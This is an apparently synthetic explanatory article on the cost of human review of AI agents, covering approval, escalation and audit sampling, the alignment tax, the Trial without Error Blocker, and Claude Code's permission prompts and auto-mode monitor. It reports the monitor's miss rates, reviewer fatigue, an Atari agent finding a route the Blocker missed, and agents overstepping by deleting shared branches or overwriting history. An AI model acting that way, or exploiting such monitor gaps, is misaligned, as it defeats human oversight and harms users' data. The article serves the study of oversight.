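# The cost of human review when AI agents are deployed in large numbers

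## Human review of AI agents and how its cost is counted

In human review of AI agents, people check what AI systems do when they act on their own. Firms use it because agents make mistakes that a person would often notice, and because someone has to answer for what an agent did. The amount of labour it takes depends on how much the agents do.

An AI agent now usually means a large language model joined to software that lets it act. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's industry department, describes a three-step loop in which the model plans how to make progress on a task, acts through its tools and observes the outcome, then starts again. Unlike a chatbot that answers one question and stops, a customer-service agent works in this loop as it reads a complaint, looks up the order, issues a refund, writes to the customer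 and checks whether anything remains to be done. The refund and the letter are *agent actions*, meaning steps that affect something outside the model, such as commands, payments or file edits.

AI agents fail in ways that human employees mostly do not. They fabricate answers, lose track of the task over long contexts, and behave differently after small changes in the wording of an instruction. Reid and colleagues write that overseeing even one agent depends on a reviewer who can understand its decisions and keep up with their pace and volume. The volume of decisions grows with the number of agents.

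### Approval, escalation and audit sampling

Firms put people in front of agent actions in three main ways, which differ in how many actions the person sees and when.

*Approval* means that a person must say yes before the action runs. For example, a travel-booking agent finds a flight and shows the fare, but buys nothing until its user taps "confirm". At such a checkpoint, according to *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026), the software intercepts the proposed action, pauses the agent, shows the reviewer the action and its context, records the decision, and resumes accordingly. Approval therefore takes the reviewer's time and delays the agent, possibly by eight hours if the reviewer is asleep.

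Under *escalation*, software or the agent itself passes selected actions to a person and lets the rest through. A shop might allow its agent to refund anything under $50 and send larger refunds to a supervisor. A risk score can replace the fixed limit. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), a guard program scores each action from 0 to 100, lets it run if the score is below a threshold, and otherwise sends it to a human. A lower threshold sends more actions to people, which raises the labour cost.

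How often agents escalate to a human varies considerably with the task. Luo and Leon-Garcia built a small prototype and ran it repeatedly on three tasks. As a research assistant, it averaged 16.8 tool calls and 1.3 requests for human review per run. In a simulated emergency response it averaged 26.0 calls and 4.3 requests, and in a supply-chain task 32.2 calls and 9.3 requests, or roughly one request for every three or four calls. A script approved every request, so the runs did not measure how well or how quickly people would have judged the requests.

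In *audit sampling*, people check a chosen or random share of actions after they have happened. The shop's manager, for example, might read 20 of the week's 1,000 replies every Friday. Reviewers need a log good enough to reconstruct what the agent did, and they cannot stop the actions they check. They can, however, estimate how often the agent goes wrong, and they get a chance to fix the cause. The quality of the estimate depends on the sample size and how rare the errors are.

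Most firms would want some mixture. Two numbers are enough to compare one mixture with another. The *review rate* is the share of all agent actions that a person reviews. The *catch rate* is the share of reviewed harmful actions that the reviewer stops or reports. A firm can review every action and still have a very low catch rate.

### Fixed costs, per-action costs and the alignment tax

Human review is one way a firm can make its agents safer. Research into better training methods and a round of training that makes a model less likely to run destructive commands are both *fixed costs*, which the developer pays once, however much customers use the model. Review is a *per-action cost* because the firm pays for every action that a person checks.

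Writers on AI safety count both as part of the *alignment tax*, the extra cost of building and running an AI system safely rather than without safeguards. *Alignment Tax*, an entry on LessWrong, a forum where much of this discussion takes place, includes developer time, computing power and lost performance as well as money. In the best case it describes, the tax is zero and nobody has a reason to deploy the unsafe version. In the worst case, the tax consumes all of the system's usefulness, so the choice is between an unsafe system and no system.

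Jan Leike, who worked on OpenAI's early instruction-following models, divided the alignment tax into three parts in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, a post from around the start of 2023. Development taxes cover researchers' time, computing, and pay for the people who label training data. Time-to-deployment taxes are the months that alignment work adds before release. Performance taxes are losses in ability, which he proposed to measure by the extra computing a model needs at each use to make up for them. If a model must always write two answers and keep the better one, its performance tax is 100%. He roughly guessed that InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, had cost 5–20% of what GPT-3 cost to develop, and he thought most of that cost would have been about the same for a model ten times larger or smaller.

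Leike's list includes human labour only as work on training, which is a fixed cost. It omits the people who review a deployed agent's actions. The cost of their work seems closest to his performance tax, since the firm pays it each time it uses the agent.

The difference shows in the average safety cost of one action:

average cost per action = F/N + r × t × w

Here F is the fixed cost, N the number of actions over which the firm spreads it, r the review rate, t the time per review and w the wage. As N grows, the fixed cost per action, F/N, shrinks towards zero, while the review cost per action, rtw, stays the same. For example, a hypothetical $50 million safety programme costs 5 cents per action over a billion actions and less than a tenth of a cent over 73 billion. A 30-second check by someone who earns $20 an hour costs about 17 cents at either scale.

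Leike thought that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers can easily switch model suppliers. If the computing behind one agent action costs two cents, reviewing every action would add more than 800% to that cost, and reviewing one in a hundred would add about 8%. A firm whose rivals review nothing could therefore check little more than 1% of actions before reaching Leike's 10%, and that share shrinks as agent work gets cheaper. This estimate is probably too pessimistic for some markets. A customer who could lose money from a wrong payment may be glad to pay for checking, whereas nobody pays extra for a model that has become worse at translation.

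The LessWrong entry credits Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, with two responses to the tax, which are to find actors willing to pay it or to reduce it. For review, reducing it mostly means using an *automated monitor*, a model or classifier that checks agent actions in place of a person or before a person does. The developer builds the monitor once, and the firm then pays for computing on each check instead of wages.

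### The labour formula

The daily cost of human review is the product of five terms:

daily cost = agents × actions per agent × review rate × time per review × wage

The number of reviewers needed each day is the total review time divided by the length of a shift. Suppose, using round numbers for illustration rather than measurements, that a million agents each take 200 actions a day and each review takes 30 seconds. Reviewing all 200 million actions would take 6 billion seconds a day, or about 1.67 million hours, which would require about 208,000 people on eight-hour shifts. At $20 an hour, this would cost $33 million a day, or about $12 billion a year. Reviewing 1% of the actions would require about 2,080 people and cost $122 million a year.

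Even this figure understates the number of employees needed, because agents can run at weekends. If each reviewer works five days in seven, full review takes about 292,000 employees, before allowing for holidays, illness, training, supervisors or breaks during the eight-hour day.

The result depends heavily on how long a review takes, which is also the figure a firm can most easily misjudge in advance. The table keeps the million agents and 200 actions, and shows how many reviewers working eight hours each are needed per day.

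| Time per review | Review rate 100% | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 34,700 | 3,470 | 347 | 35 |
| 30 seconds | 208,000 | 20,800 | 2,080 | 208 |
| 5 minutes | 2,080,000 | 208,000 | 20,800 | 2,080 |

The same 208,000 people could spend 30 seconds on every item or five minutes on each of a tenth of them. The better choice depends on whether anyone can tell beforehand which tenth to study. Escalation rates in practice may also be well above 1%. If each review took 30 seconds and the ratio of reviews to tool calls matched those in Luo and Leon-Garcia's three tasks, the million agents would need roughly 16,000, 34,000 or 60,000 reviewers, depending on the task.

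### What each cut gives up

A firm can reduce review by running fewer agents or having them take fewer actions, but those are what it sells. It can also bundle actions, so that a person approves a plan of twenty commands at once. The reviewer then relies on the agent to carry out the plan as written. Bundling can also help the reviewer, because some harm is visible only in a sequence of actions. Luo and Leon-Garcia give the example of a database read that is acceptable by itself but may indicate a data leak when an external message follows it. A reviewer who sees one action at a time could approve both without noticing the possible leak.

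The review rate can be cut more than any other term, but no one sees the actions that go unreviewed. Suppose that one action in 100,000 is harmful, which makes 2,000 harmful actions a day in the example. A random 1% sample includes about 20 of them. With a catch rate of 80%, reviewers find 16, after the fact, and the other 1,984 go undetected. Escalation can catch far more if the guard program ranks risky actions well, but if it ranks them badly, the firm pays 2,080 people to review the wrong actions.

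Time per review can fall because reviewers are shown better evidence, which is an improvement, but it can also fall for a bad reason. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites experiments in which people engaged more with an AI system's output when checking it took less effort, and recommends that review tools make claims of correctness easy to challenge. It also cautions that researchers have rarely tested whether findings about AI suggestions apply to actions that an agent takes by itself.

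Haste can lead reviewers to approve requests they should have refused. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, points to patent offices, where promotion reduces the hours an examiner has for each application. After a promotion, examiners search less and grant more, and the patents they grant are on average less valid. An agent's request to run a command is much smaller than a patent application, so the size of the effect may not transfer, but one would expect it to run in the same direction. A high volume of requests also causes approval fatigue, the decline in a reviewer's attention after many similar, mostly harmless requests.

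The remaining term in the formula is the wage. A firm can lower it by hiring cheaper reviewers, but they may know less about what they are reviewing, and less accurate review can mean that more cases have to be reviewed. *READY or Not* (2026) calculates how many cases a firm must send to people to reach a given reliability, under different assumptions about how often the reviewers are right. Lowering their assumed success rate from 90% to 80% raised the average share of cases sent to review by 23 percentage points, to 76.3%. The weaker reviewers would therefore have to be about 30% cheaper to leave the bill unchanged. With these reviewers, no policy that let the agent handle any cases itself got above 77.5% reliability. The success rates are assumptions, not measurements of real reviewers, but the mechanism seems sound. Poor review cannot make up for an unreliable agent, so the firm has to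 buy more review or accept worse outcomes.

Naito treats review as possible only while the number of items multiplied by the time per item stays within the reviewers' available hours. If the number of items compounds while a firm adds a steady number of reviewers each year, the work will eventually exceed those hours, however large the starting margin. With 30% annual growth and no further hiring, doubling the staff delays that point by 2.6 years, and permanently cutting the review load by 95% delays it by 11.4. By the same arithmetic, if agents' actions double annually, a firm that drops its review rate from 100% to 1% will need the 208,000 people again after about six and a half years.

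There are two reasons to be careful about applying Naito's argument to firms. First, Naito assumes that hiring is linear, but a firm whose revenue grows with its agents could also expand its review staff at a compound rate. In that case, by Naito's algebra, the load overtakes capacity only if it grows faster. Second, Naito wrote about patent offices, courts and journals, which cannot control how much work arrives, whereas a firm chooses how many agents to run. A firm that ran only as many agents as its reviewers could follow would never hit the limit, but it would sell less than a competitor that did not restrict itself in this way.

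### How the calculation entered AI safety research

Researchers worried about the cost of oversight before language-model agents existed. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), a research agenda by researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, described five problems that could lead machine-learning systems to cause accidents. One was *scalable oversight*, which arises when a system's designer knows what good behaviour looks like, or can at least evaluate it, but finds the evaluation too expensive to carry out often.

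"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" uses an office-cleaning robot as its running example. The ideal measure of the robot's work might be how happy the user would be after examining the result for a few hours. Nobody has time to do that for every training attempt, so the designer uses a quicker check, such as whether any dirt is visible. A robot trained on that check may learn to hide the mess.

To make better use of a limited oversight budget, Amodei and colleagues proposed research on a form of reinforcement learning (training by reward and penalty) in which the agent sees its true reward on only a small fraction of attempts and must learn easier-to-obtain substitutes for the rest. The fully evaluated attempts could be chosen at random, or the agent could request the ones most useful for learning. They suggested starting with simple control tasks and showing the reward on a random 10% of attempts,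 to test whether the agent could learn nearly as well as when it sees the reward every time. These methods closely resemble audit sampling and escalation, but they oversee training, so their cost ends once training is finished.

In a short passage on exploration, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" discusses having an agent check potentially unsafe actions with a human. The paper warns that the agent might take too many such actions for a person to check, or take them too fast for a person to judge. The agent would need to be a good judge of which of its own actions are risky, and to have something safe to do while it waits for an answer. The passage gives no figures.

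*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) describes an attempt to train an agent without a single catastrophe. Ordinary reinforcement learning cannot do this, because the agent learns that an action is bad by trying it. The researchers therefore had a person check the agent's moves in three Atari video games. At each step the person saw the state of the game and the agent's proposed move. If the move was catastrophic, the person replaced it with a safe one and the agent received a penalty. Two of the researchers watched for about four and a half hours, with the games slowed down to human speed. The team then trained an image classifier, called the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions, and it took over for another 12 to 24 hours of play at full speed.

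Atari games contain no real catastrophes, so the team chose events to count as catastrophes. In Pong, the catastrophe was moving the paddle near the bottom of the screen; in Space Invaders, it was the agent shooting its own defensive barriers; and in Road Runner, it was losing a life on the first level. A player could avoid each of these at the last moment, so the overseer needed no skill at the game.

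Agents without oversight committed more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With the person and then the Blocker in place, the agents in Pong and Space Invaders committed none and still learned to play well. The Pong Blocker also worked unchanged on different agents, including one that the team had rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. This makes the scheme attractive on cost, because four hours of human attention produced a Blocker that the researchers could reuse, and the human time needed no longer grew with the number of actions.

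The team also tried penalties without blocking, but that agent never stopped causing catastrophes. In Pong, they traced this to forgetting. After a long stretch of good behaviour, the agent forgot to avoid the forbidden zone and had to enter it again to relearn. Blocking therefore had to continue. This is weaker evidence about present-day agents than it looks, because the Atari agents kept learning as they played and a deployed language model usually does not.

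Road Runner went less well. The final version of the Blocker cut deaths fiftyfold, from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame, but did not eliminate them. An earlier version worked for 16 million frames, and then the death rate climbed almost to that of an agent without any guard. By dying at the right moment, the agent could repeat the first level, where it scored more points than on the second. The Blocker had learned to prevent the usual way of doing this, but the agent found another through random exploration. It ran along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the Coyote, a position that the Blocker apparently failed to recognise as dangerous. The researchers looked through the 20,000 frames of training data, spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels and retrained the Blocker, which lowered the average death rate by a factor of 20. The correction took little extra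 human labour, but it came only after the failure had occurred and someone had watched the videos.

Saunders and colleagues then asked how much human time the method would need elsewhere. Their formula was:

C = t × ρ × N

The total time a person spends watching is C = t × ρ × N, where t is the time to judge one observation, ρ is the number of observations the person must watch for each catastrophe, and N is the number of catastrophes the Blocker needs as training examples. In Pong, a judgement took 0.8 seconds, a catastrophic move came up once in 166 observations, and the Blocker needed 120 examples, so C was a little over four hours.

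ρ was small at first because a new agent blunders constantly. Once the Pong agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, ρ rose to about 100,000. If the team had started with an agent that already behaved that well, collecting the same 120 examples to teach a classifier one very simple rule would have taken 110 days of continuous watching, or about 333 eight-hour working days. Montezuma's Revenge is a harder game, in which an agent might need 100 million frames to reach all the rooms with dangerous ledges. The team estimated that it would take at least a year of human time. At Pong's 0.8 seconds a frame, it would take about two and a half years of continuous watching. They concluded that their implementation would not scale, and in a later conference abstract Saunders and colleagues described having a human ready to intervene at all times as "prohibitively expensive for current algorithms".

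Review has the same problem in deployment as in training. If reviewers don't know which actions are suspect, the cost of catching one harmful action is the cost of one review divided by the product of the catch rate and the share of actions that are harmful. At 17 cents a review and a catch rate of 80%, that is about $2,100 when one action in 10,000 is harmful, and about $210,000 when one in a million is. As agents become safer, each catch costs more, and a manager who looks only at what reviewers find will see the same spending produce fewer catches each year. Whether review is still worth its cost depends on how severe the rare harms are.

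Saunders and colleagues listed several ways to reduce the human time needed. A Blocker could learn from fewer examples, or the agent could deliberately seek out catastrophes early, while a person was still watching. Another option was escalation, in which the agent calls a person only when it approaches a dangerous or unfamiliar situation. They said that the algorithm that decides when to ask must then never miss a new kind of catastrophe, and must either block the action itself or make sure that a person is watching.

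In most systems that let people correct a robot while it learns, the operator still has to watch, decide when to step in and supply the correction. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes a program that learns alongside the robot and does this instead: it decides when to intervene, chooses the corrective action and returns control. A person can still take over as a backup.

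## Permission prompts in Claude Code

Claude Code is a programming agent made by Anthropic. A developer describes a task in ordinary language, and the agent reads the project's files, edits them and runs shell commands, which can start programs, delete files or send data over the internet. Until August 2026, its default setting required the developer's approval for nearly every action that changed something.

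Permission prompts in Claude Code are the simplest form of approval, except that the reviewers are Anthropic's customers. Anthropic doesn't pay for their time, but the reviewing hurts Anthropic indirectly when customers find the product slow or turn the checks off.

### Approving one action at a time

In the setting that Anthropic's *Permission modes* calls Manual mode, the agent can read project files freely but needs approval for most actions that edit files, run shell commands or use the network. The developer sees the proposed command and can approve it, approve it and select "don't ask again", or refuse it.

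To fix a failing test, an agent might ask permission to run the test, edit a file, install a missing package and run the test again. That small job takes four prompts, all for harmless actions. Anthropic says the average user spends 20 hours a week in Claude Code. Its post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (7 August 2026) estimates that prompts force developers to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions every day. At 200 prompts a day and 30 seconds each, careful review would take 100 minutes. At two seconds each, it would take less than seven minutes, but two seconds is barely enough to read a command, let alone work out its effects.

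### How users avoid the prompts

Many users get rid of the prompts instead. Besides choosing "don't ask again", they can write an *allow-rule*, a line in a settings file that approves a class of commands in advance. A narrow rule might cover only the project's test command, while a broad one might cover every command that starts with "python". The broad rule permits almost anything, since a Python program can delete or upload files. Bypass mode, which users start with an option Anthropic named "dangerously skip permissions", drops nearly all prompts and checks.

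According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written an allow-rule for shell commands by hand as of June 2026, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic also reports that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% had rules for interpreters such as Python, which it considers essentially equivalent, but it doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with a rule. About 62% of users had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command at least once, and 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. Users therefore reviewed well under 100% of actions, even though approving each one was the default.

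*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with how agents handled users' files, and finds that the way users reviewed actions contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had let the agent act without prompts, often because the alternative was hundreds of prompts per session. In 31 the prompt gave the user too little information to judge the action. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains. These reports cannot show how often such problems occur, because users rarely report the sessions in which bypass mode works.

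Users can also cut the number of prompts with a *sandbox*, an isolated part of the machine where commands can do little damage. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Anthropic has reported an 84% reduction in prompts from this method, which would leave 32 of the 200. But the developer has to configure each new capability, and tasks that need the network or the host machine break the isolation.

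Experience makes people more willing to let the agent run. Anthropic analysed millions of interactions for a study published in February 2026. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Over the same range, the share of work steps that users interrupted rose from about 5% to about 9%.

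Anthropic interprets this as a shift from new users checking each step beforehand, and so rarely needing to interrupt, to experienced users watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, and it would mean that experienced users still supervise. But an interruption can come after a database has already been deleted, and users at every level of experience left more than 90% of steps alone. Anthropic also cautions that some of the rise may come from users changing the default to suit preferences they already had (*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, as reproduced by The Greek Courier, 2026). People who last for 750 sessions may also have been more trusting from the start.

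### What the approval rate can show

In March 2026 Anthropic reported that users approved 93% of permission prompts, and in August it reported 97%. It took the August figure as a sign that many users approve prompts by reflex. It compared this with the plans Claude Code can write before it changes anything, 39% of which users rejected.

A 97% approval rate alone shows little about how carefully people review requests. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a perfect reviewer who refuses only harmful requests will approve 99.9%, which is more than Claude Code's users approve. The comparison with plans is also limited, because people reject even safe plans when they prefer a different approach. Still, it suggests that the same users will read and think about a request when it is infrequent and informative about the work. The rise from 93% to 97% could reflect growing fatigue, better models or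 a different mix of requests, and Anthropic does not explain how it calculated either figure.

In an independent study, *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than others, perhaps because heavy users both hear about more incidents and approve more requests. The respondents were volunteers describing their own habits, so the 61% figure cannot be generalized to all developers. The survey does show that people who review code carefully may not review commands as carefully, even though a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the finished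 code.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115. How closely participants checked an action depended on their trust in the agent, the importance of the task, the time pressure and the possible consequences. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems not treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because they may only reflect fatigue. Claude Code's "Don't ask again" option does treat approval as a stable preference, so a single approval given out of fatigue can become a standing rule.

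They also describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Yan compared approval of each action, automated review by a model, and policies that the participants wrote in advance. The policies blocked the least overreach, and a human had explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions as they came up. The study gives little reason to expect that better allow-rules would fix the permission prompt.

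### Auto mode and its errors

In March 2026, Anthropic introduced *auto mode*, in which an automated monitor makes most of the decisions that Manual mode leaves to the user. *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the launch announcement, presented it as a middle path between constant approvals and no checks.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the procedure. Actions that cannot change anything, such as searching files, run immediately, as do edits to files inside the project, which the developer can inspect and undo later. Shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project go to the monitor, a Claude model instructed to judge what the action would really do and whether the user authorised it.

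The monitor first makes a quick pass that outputs only yes or no and errs towards blocking. If that pass would block the action, the monitor makes a second pass over the same material and reasons at length before deciding. If it still blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Auto mode also suspends the broadest allow-rules, which would otherwise let the riskiest commands run without the monitor checking them.

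In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of development in a project. The agent lists the branches on the shared server and tries to delete them. The monitor should block this because the deletion is irreversible and the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

In its March post Anthropic published the monitor's error rates on three sets of actions.

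| Test set | Error | First pass only | Both passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions by agents of Anthropic employees | Harmless action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Harmful action allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Harmful action allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second pass trades some safety for fewer interruptions. If an agent takes 200 harmless actions a day, the first pass alone would mistakenly block 17 of them, while both passes together would block fewer than one. But the share of overreaching actions that get through rises from 6.6% to 17%. Anthropic could have used a stricter monitor, but the false alarms would have brought back many of the interruptions the company was trying to remove.

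The 17% miss rate comes from 52 cases, or about nine misses, so the true rate could be between 9% and 30%. The cases come from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so they exclude any harm nobody noticed. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the monitor identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented. For example, a user had asked the agent to tidy a proposed code change, and the monitor treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history.

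Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, later tested a stronger monitor on harder cases, using synthetic harmful actions designed to find its gaps. The monitor's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic gave it more information about the environment it protects.

In March Anthropic conceded that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully. Whether it improves on Manual mode overall depends on how many users are that careful.

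### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic's August post describes a test of whether people approve dangerous commands in permission prompts. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study rather than on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the vendor was measuring. Partway through each session, one ordinary permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so an approval did no damage.

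The testers caught the dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 cases, or 13.6%. The monitor blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also gives the number of commands on which the testers and the monitor disagreed, and the other entries in this table are calculated from these figures by subtraction.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
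| Monitor allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

A firm that used both human review and the monitor would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than with the monitor alone. People caught about 5% of the 116 commands that the monitor allowed, against about 15% of those it blocked, so the commands the monitor missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too. The estimate of 943 assumes that reviewers would behave the same way with a monitor in place. They might read more carefully because they see fewer requests, or less carefully because they assume the monitor has already caught the problems.

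Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the monitor's catch rate stayed flat. Anthropic attributes the decline to session length. However, each tester saw only one dangerous prompt, so the figures compare different people instead of tracking the same people as they tire. Those who reached 50 prompts before the dangerous one may have been faster and less careful from the start, and Anthropic does not state whether it randomized when the dangerous prompt appeared. Even if fatigue explains the whole decline, it cannot be the main reason for the low catch rate, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session.

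Readers have several reasons to discount the result. Anthropic sells the product, designed the comparison and reported it in the post that announced the new default. It also gains when customers use agents more, and it says that business customers who adopt auto mode ship about 25% more code changes. The testers had nothing to lose if a command wiped a project that wasn't theirs, whereas developers with their own work on the machine may check commands more carefully. On the other hand, people usually take more care when they know someone is evaluating them.

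The experiment also has no false-alarm rate for either side, so a monitor that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The 0.4% false-alarm rate from March suggests that Anthropic's monitor does not block everything, but that figure comes from different actions and an earlier version of the monitor.

These objections probably affect the exact numbers more than the ranking. To match the monitor, working developers would have to catch dangerous commands about six and a half times as often as the testers did. A personal stake in the code seems unlikely to make that much difference, and Yan's participants also approved most of the harmful actions they were shown.

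### Evidence from real sessions

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of any harm and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live customer database. Harm of severity 7 or above that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate was lower in auto mode at every severity level Anthropic tested.

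This evidence is weaker than the experiment's. Users chose their own mode, and people who work on live systems may keep manual approval because their mistakes can do more damage. Some of the manual sessions may also have included commands that an allow-rule let through without a prompt. Harm from those commands would not show that review failed, because no one was asked to review them.

The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If Anthropic's systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto-mode sessions, for example, serious unintended harm would occur in at least 0.063% of all manual sessions and at least 0.072% of all auto-mode sessions, so auto mode would have the higher rate of known harm. Anthropic does not publish the flagging rates. The model that graded the sessions could also have made errors, but these would explain the gap only if they differed between the two modes.

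### Why reviewers stop noticing

Habituation is the most familiar cause. Wu and colleagues cite studies which found that people give less attention to repeated security warnings over time. Permission prompts are particularly bad in this respect because dangerous and harmless requests appear in the same box with the same buttons. Turan models this kind of decline mathematically for a reviewer who tires.

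A second cause is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestion even when it is wrong. When a prompt appears, the agent has already chosen the command, so the developer is judging a recommendation. The effect of a recommendation can be strong. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* describes an experiment, published by Anthropic in October 2026, in which 50 analysts used Claude Code to evaluate a fictional advice programme for farms. For each of four choices of method, the researchers secretly told the agent to favour one of two reasonable options, picked at random. The analysts took the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the roughly 50% expected if the agent had no influence. Analysts who had already stated a preference changed their choice in 60% of cases when the agent argued for the other option, and in 6% when it agreed with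 them.

This differs somewhat from approving a dangerous command. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* points out that the researchers set up the agents to persuade and that every option was defensible, so an analyst who followed a good argument made no mistake. The effect on the final recommendation was also smaller. 54% of analysts recommended expanding the programme when the agent favoured expansion, compared with 36% when it favoured something else.

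Apart from repetition, the rarity of harmful requests also makes them easier to miss. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had volunteers look for tools in cluttered pictures, a task somewhat like screening baggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. People who seldom find anything stop searching sooner. Psychologists call this the *low-prevalence effect*. Reading a shell command is not a visual search, so these percentages do not apply to it, but a developer who has never seen a harmful request has the same reason to stop looking early.

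If the effect does apply, reviewers will catch a smaller share of harmful actions as agents become safer. The earlier estimate of about $2,100 per harmful action caught, when one action in 10,000 is harmful, was based on reviewers catching 80% of them. At the testers' rate of 13.6%, the cost rises to about $12,300, and at 5% to about $33,000. These estimates also assume that each review takes 30 seconds. A review that takes two seconds costs far less, but the firm gets little benefit from it.

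Loss of skill develops over months instead of minutes. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the idea to a 1983 essay by Lisanne Bainbridge, who called it an irony of automation. The more a machine does, the less practice its operators get, and the less able they are to take over when it fails. A developer who has not managed a database by hand for a year may read a destructive database command carefully and still miss the problem. The evidence for this is more indirect. The paper draws on automation research and on studies of tasks such as essay writing, and nobody has followed a group of Claude Code users to see whether they get worse at judging commands.

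### Redesigning the review or replacing it

Mitchell and colleagues, at the AI company Hugging Face and the research institute Data & Society, summarise their position as "oversight degrades the overseer". They argue that developers of agents measure speed and task completion while leaving the user to supervise a stream of actions too dense and fast to follow. They propose giving the reviewer's needs as much weight as the agent's abilities.

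Some proposals change how reviewers make each decision. Reviewers could write down their own view before they see the agent's recommendation, which should weaken automation bias. At high-stakes points, the software could prompt them to state the assumption behind their approval. It could also present a finished unit of work as a batch. Other proposals are for the organisation using the agent, which could enforce breaks, rotate people between tasks, and have them do some work without AI to preserve their skills. It could also give the review to someone who does not benefit from the approval, whereas in Claude Code the reviewer is usually the person waiting for the job to finish.

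They also recommend *canaries*, known errors that the firm plants among the agent's actions to check whether reviewers catch them. Anthropic's experiment in effect gave each of 1,053 people a single canary. A firm could do this routinely. One planted command in every 50 prompts would add only 2% to the number of requests, would measure the catch rate continuously, and might counter the low-prevalence effect because reviewers would occasionally find something. The measurements are also a form of workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge, and managers could misuse them to judge staff.

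They answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. A search engine returns results for a user to judge, they argue, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as a plan unfolds. They reply that better explanations and logs would not solve the problem either, because these help only a reviewer who still has the attention and skill to use them. They also warn of a feedback loop. If developers train agents on user approvals, and tired users approve whatever sounds confident, training will reward agents for sounding confident.

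Anthropic chose to take most of the decisions away from the reviewer. In February it had already argued against rules that require approval of every agent action, saying they add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Its August results support that argument for the ordinary prompt. They do not count against a redesigned review, because Anthropic compared its monitor with a weak form of human review, in which someone trying to get other work done is shown a stream of one-line commands. Nobody has run the same experiment with batches, canaries and rested reviewers. The position paper by Mitchell and colleagues has no such trial either and draws on findings from other settings.

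Redesigned review would also take more time or money. If friction raises the time per prompt from two seconds back to 30, the developer with 200 prompts a day again spends 100 minutes on them. A separate reviewer adds a salary. Mitchell and colleagues concede that users may dislike systems that reduce their overreliance, which is a serious commercial problem when users can easily switch to a competing agent. The plausible redesign therefore asks for far fewer approvals and makes each one meaningful. Mitchell and colleagues recommend clear limits within which an agent may act alone, and automated checks for whatever needs no human judgement. Auto mode comes fairly close to that, although they want such checks to supplement human review and Anthropic mostly uses them to replace it.

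Replacing developers' review with an AI monitor creates a risk that catch rates don't measure. A blind spot in the monitor lets the same kind of command through for every customer, whereas careless developers make different mistakes. Someone also has to check the monitor, and the *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) warns that as developers use AI to oversee AI, people may struggle to verify the oversight itself. Anthropic's published error rates help, but outsiders would need access to the monitor and to realistic cases to reproduce them.

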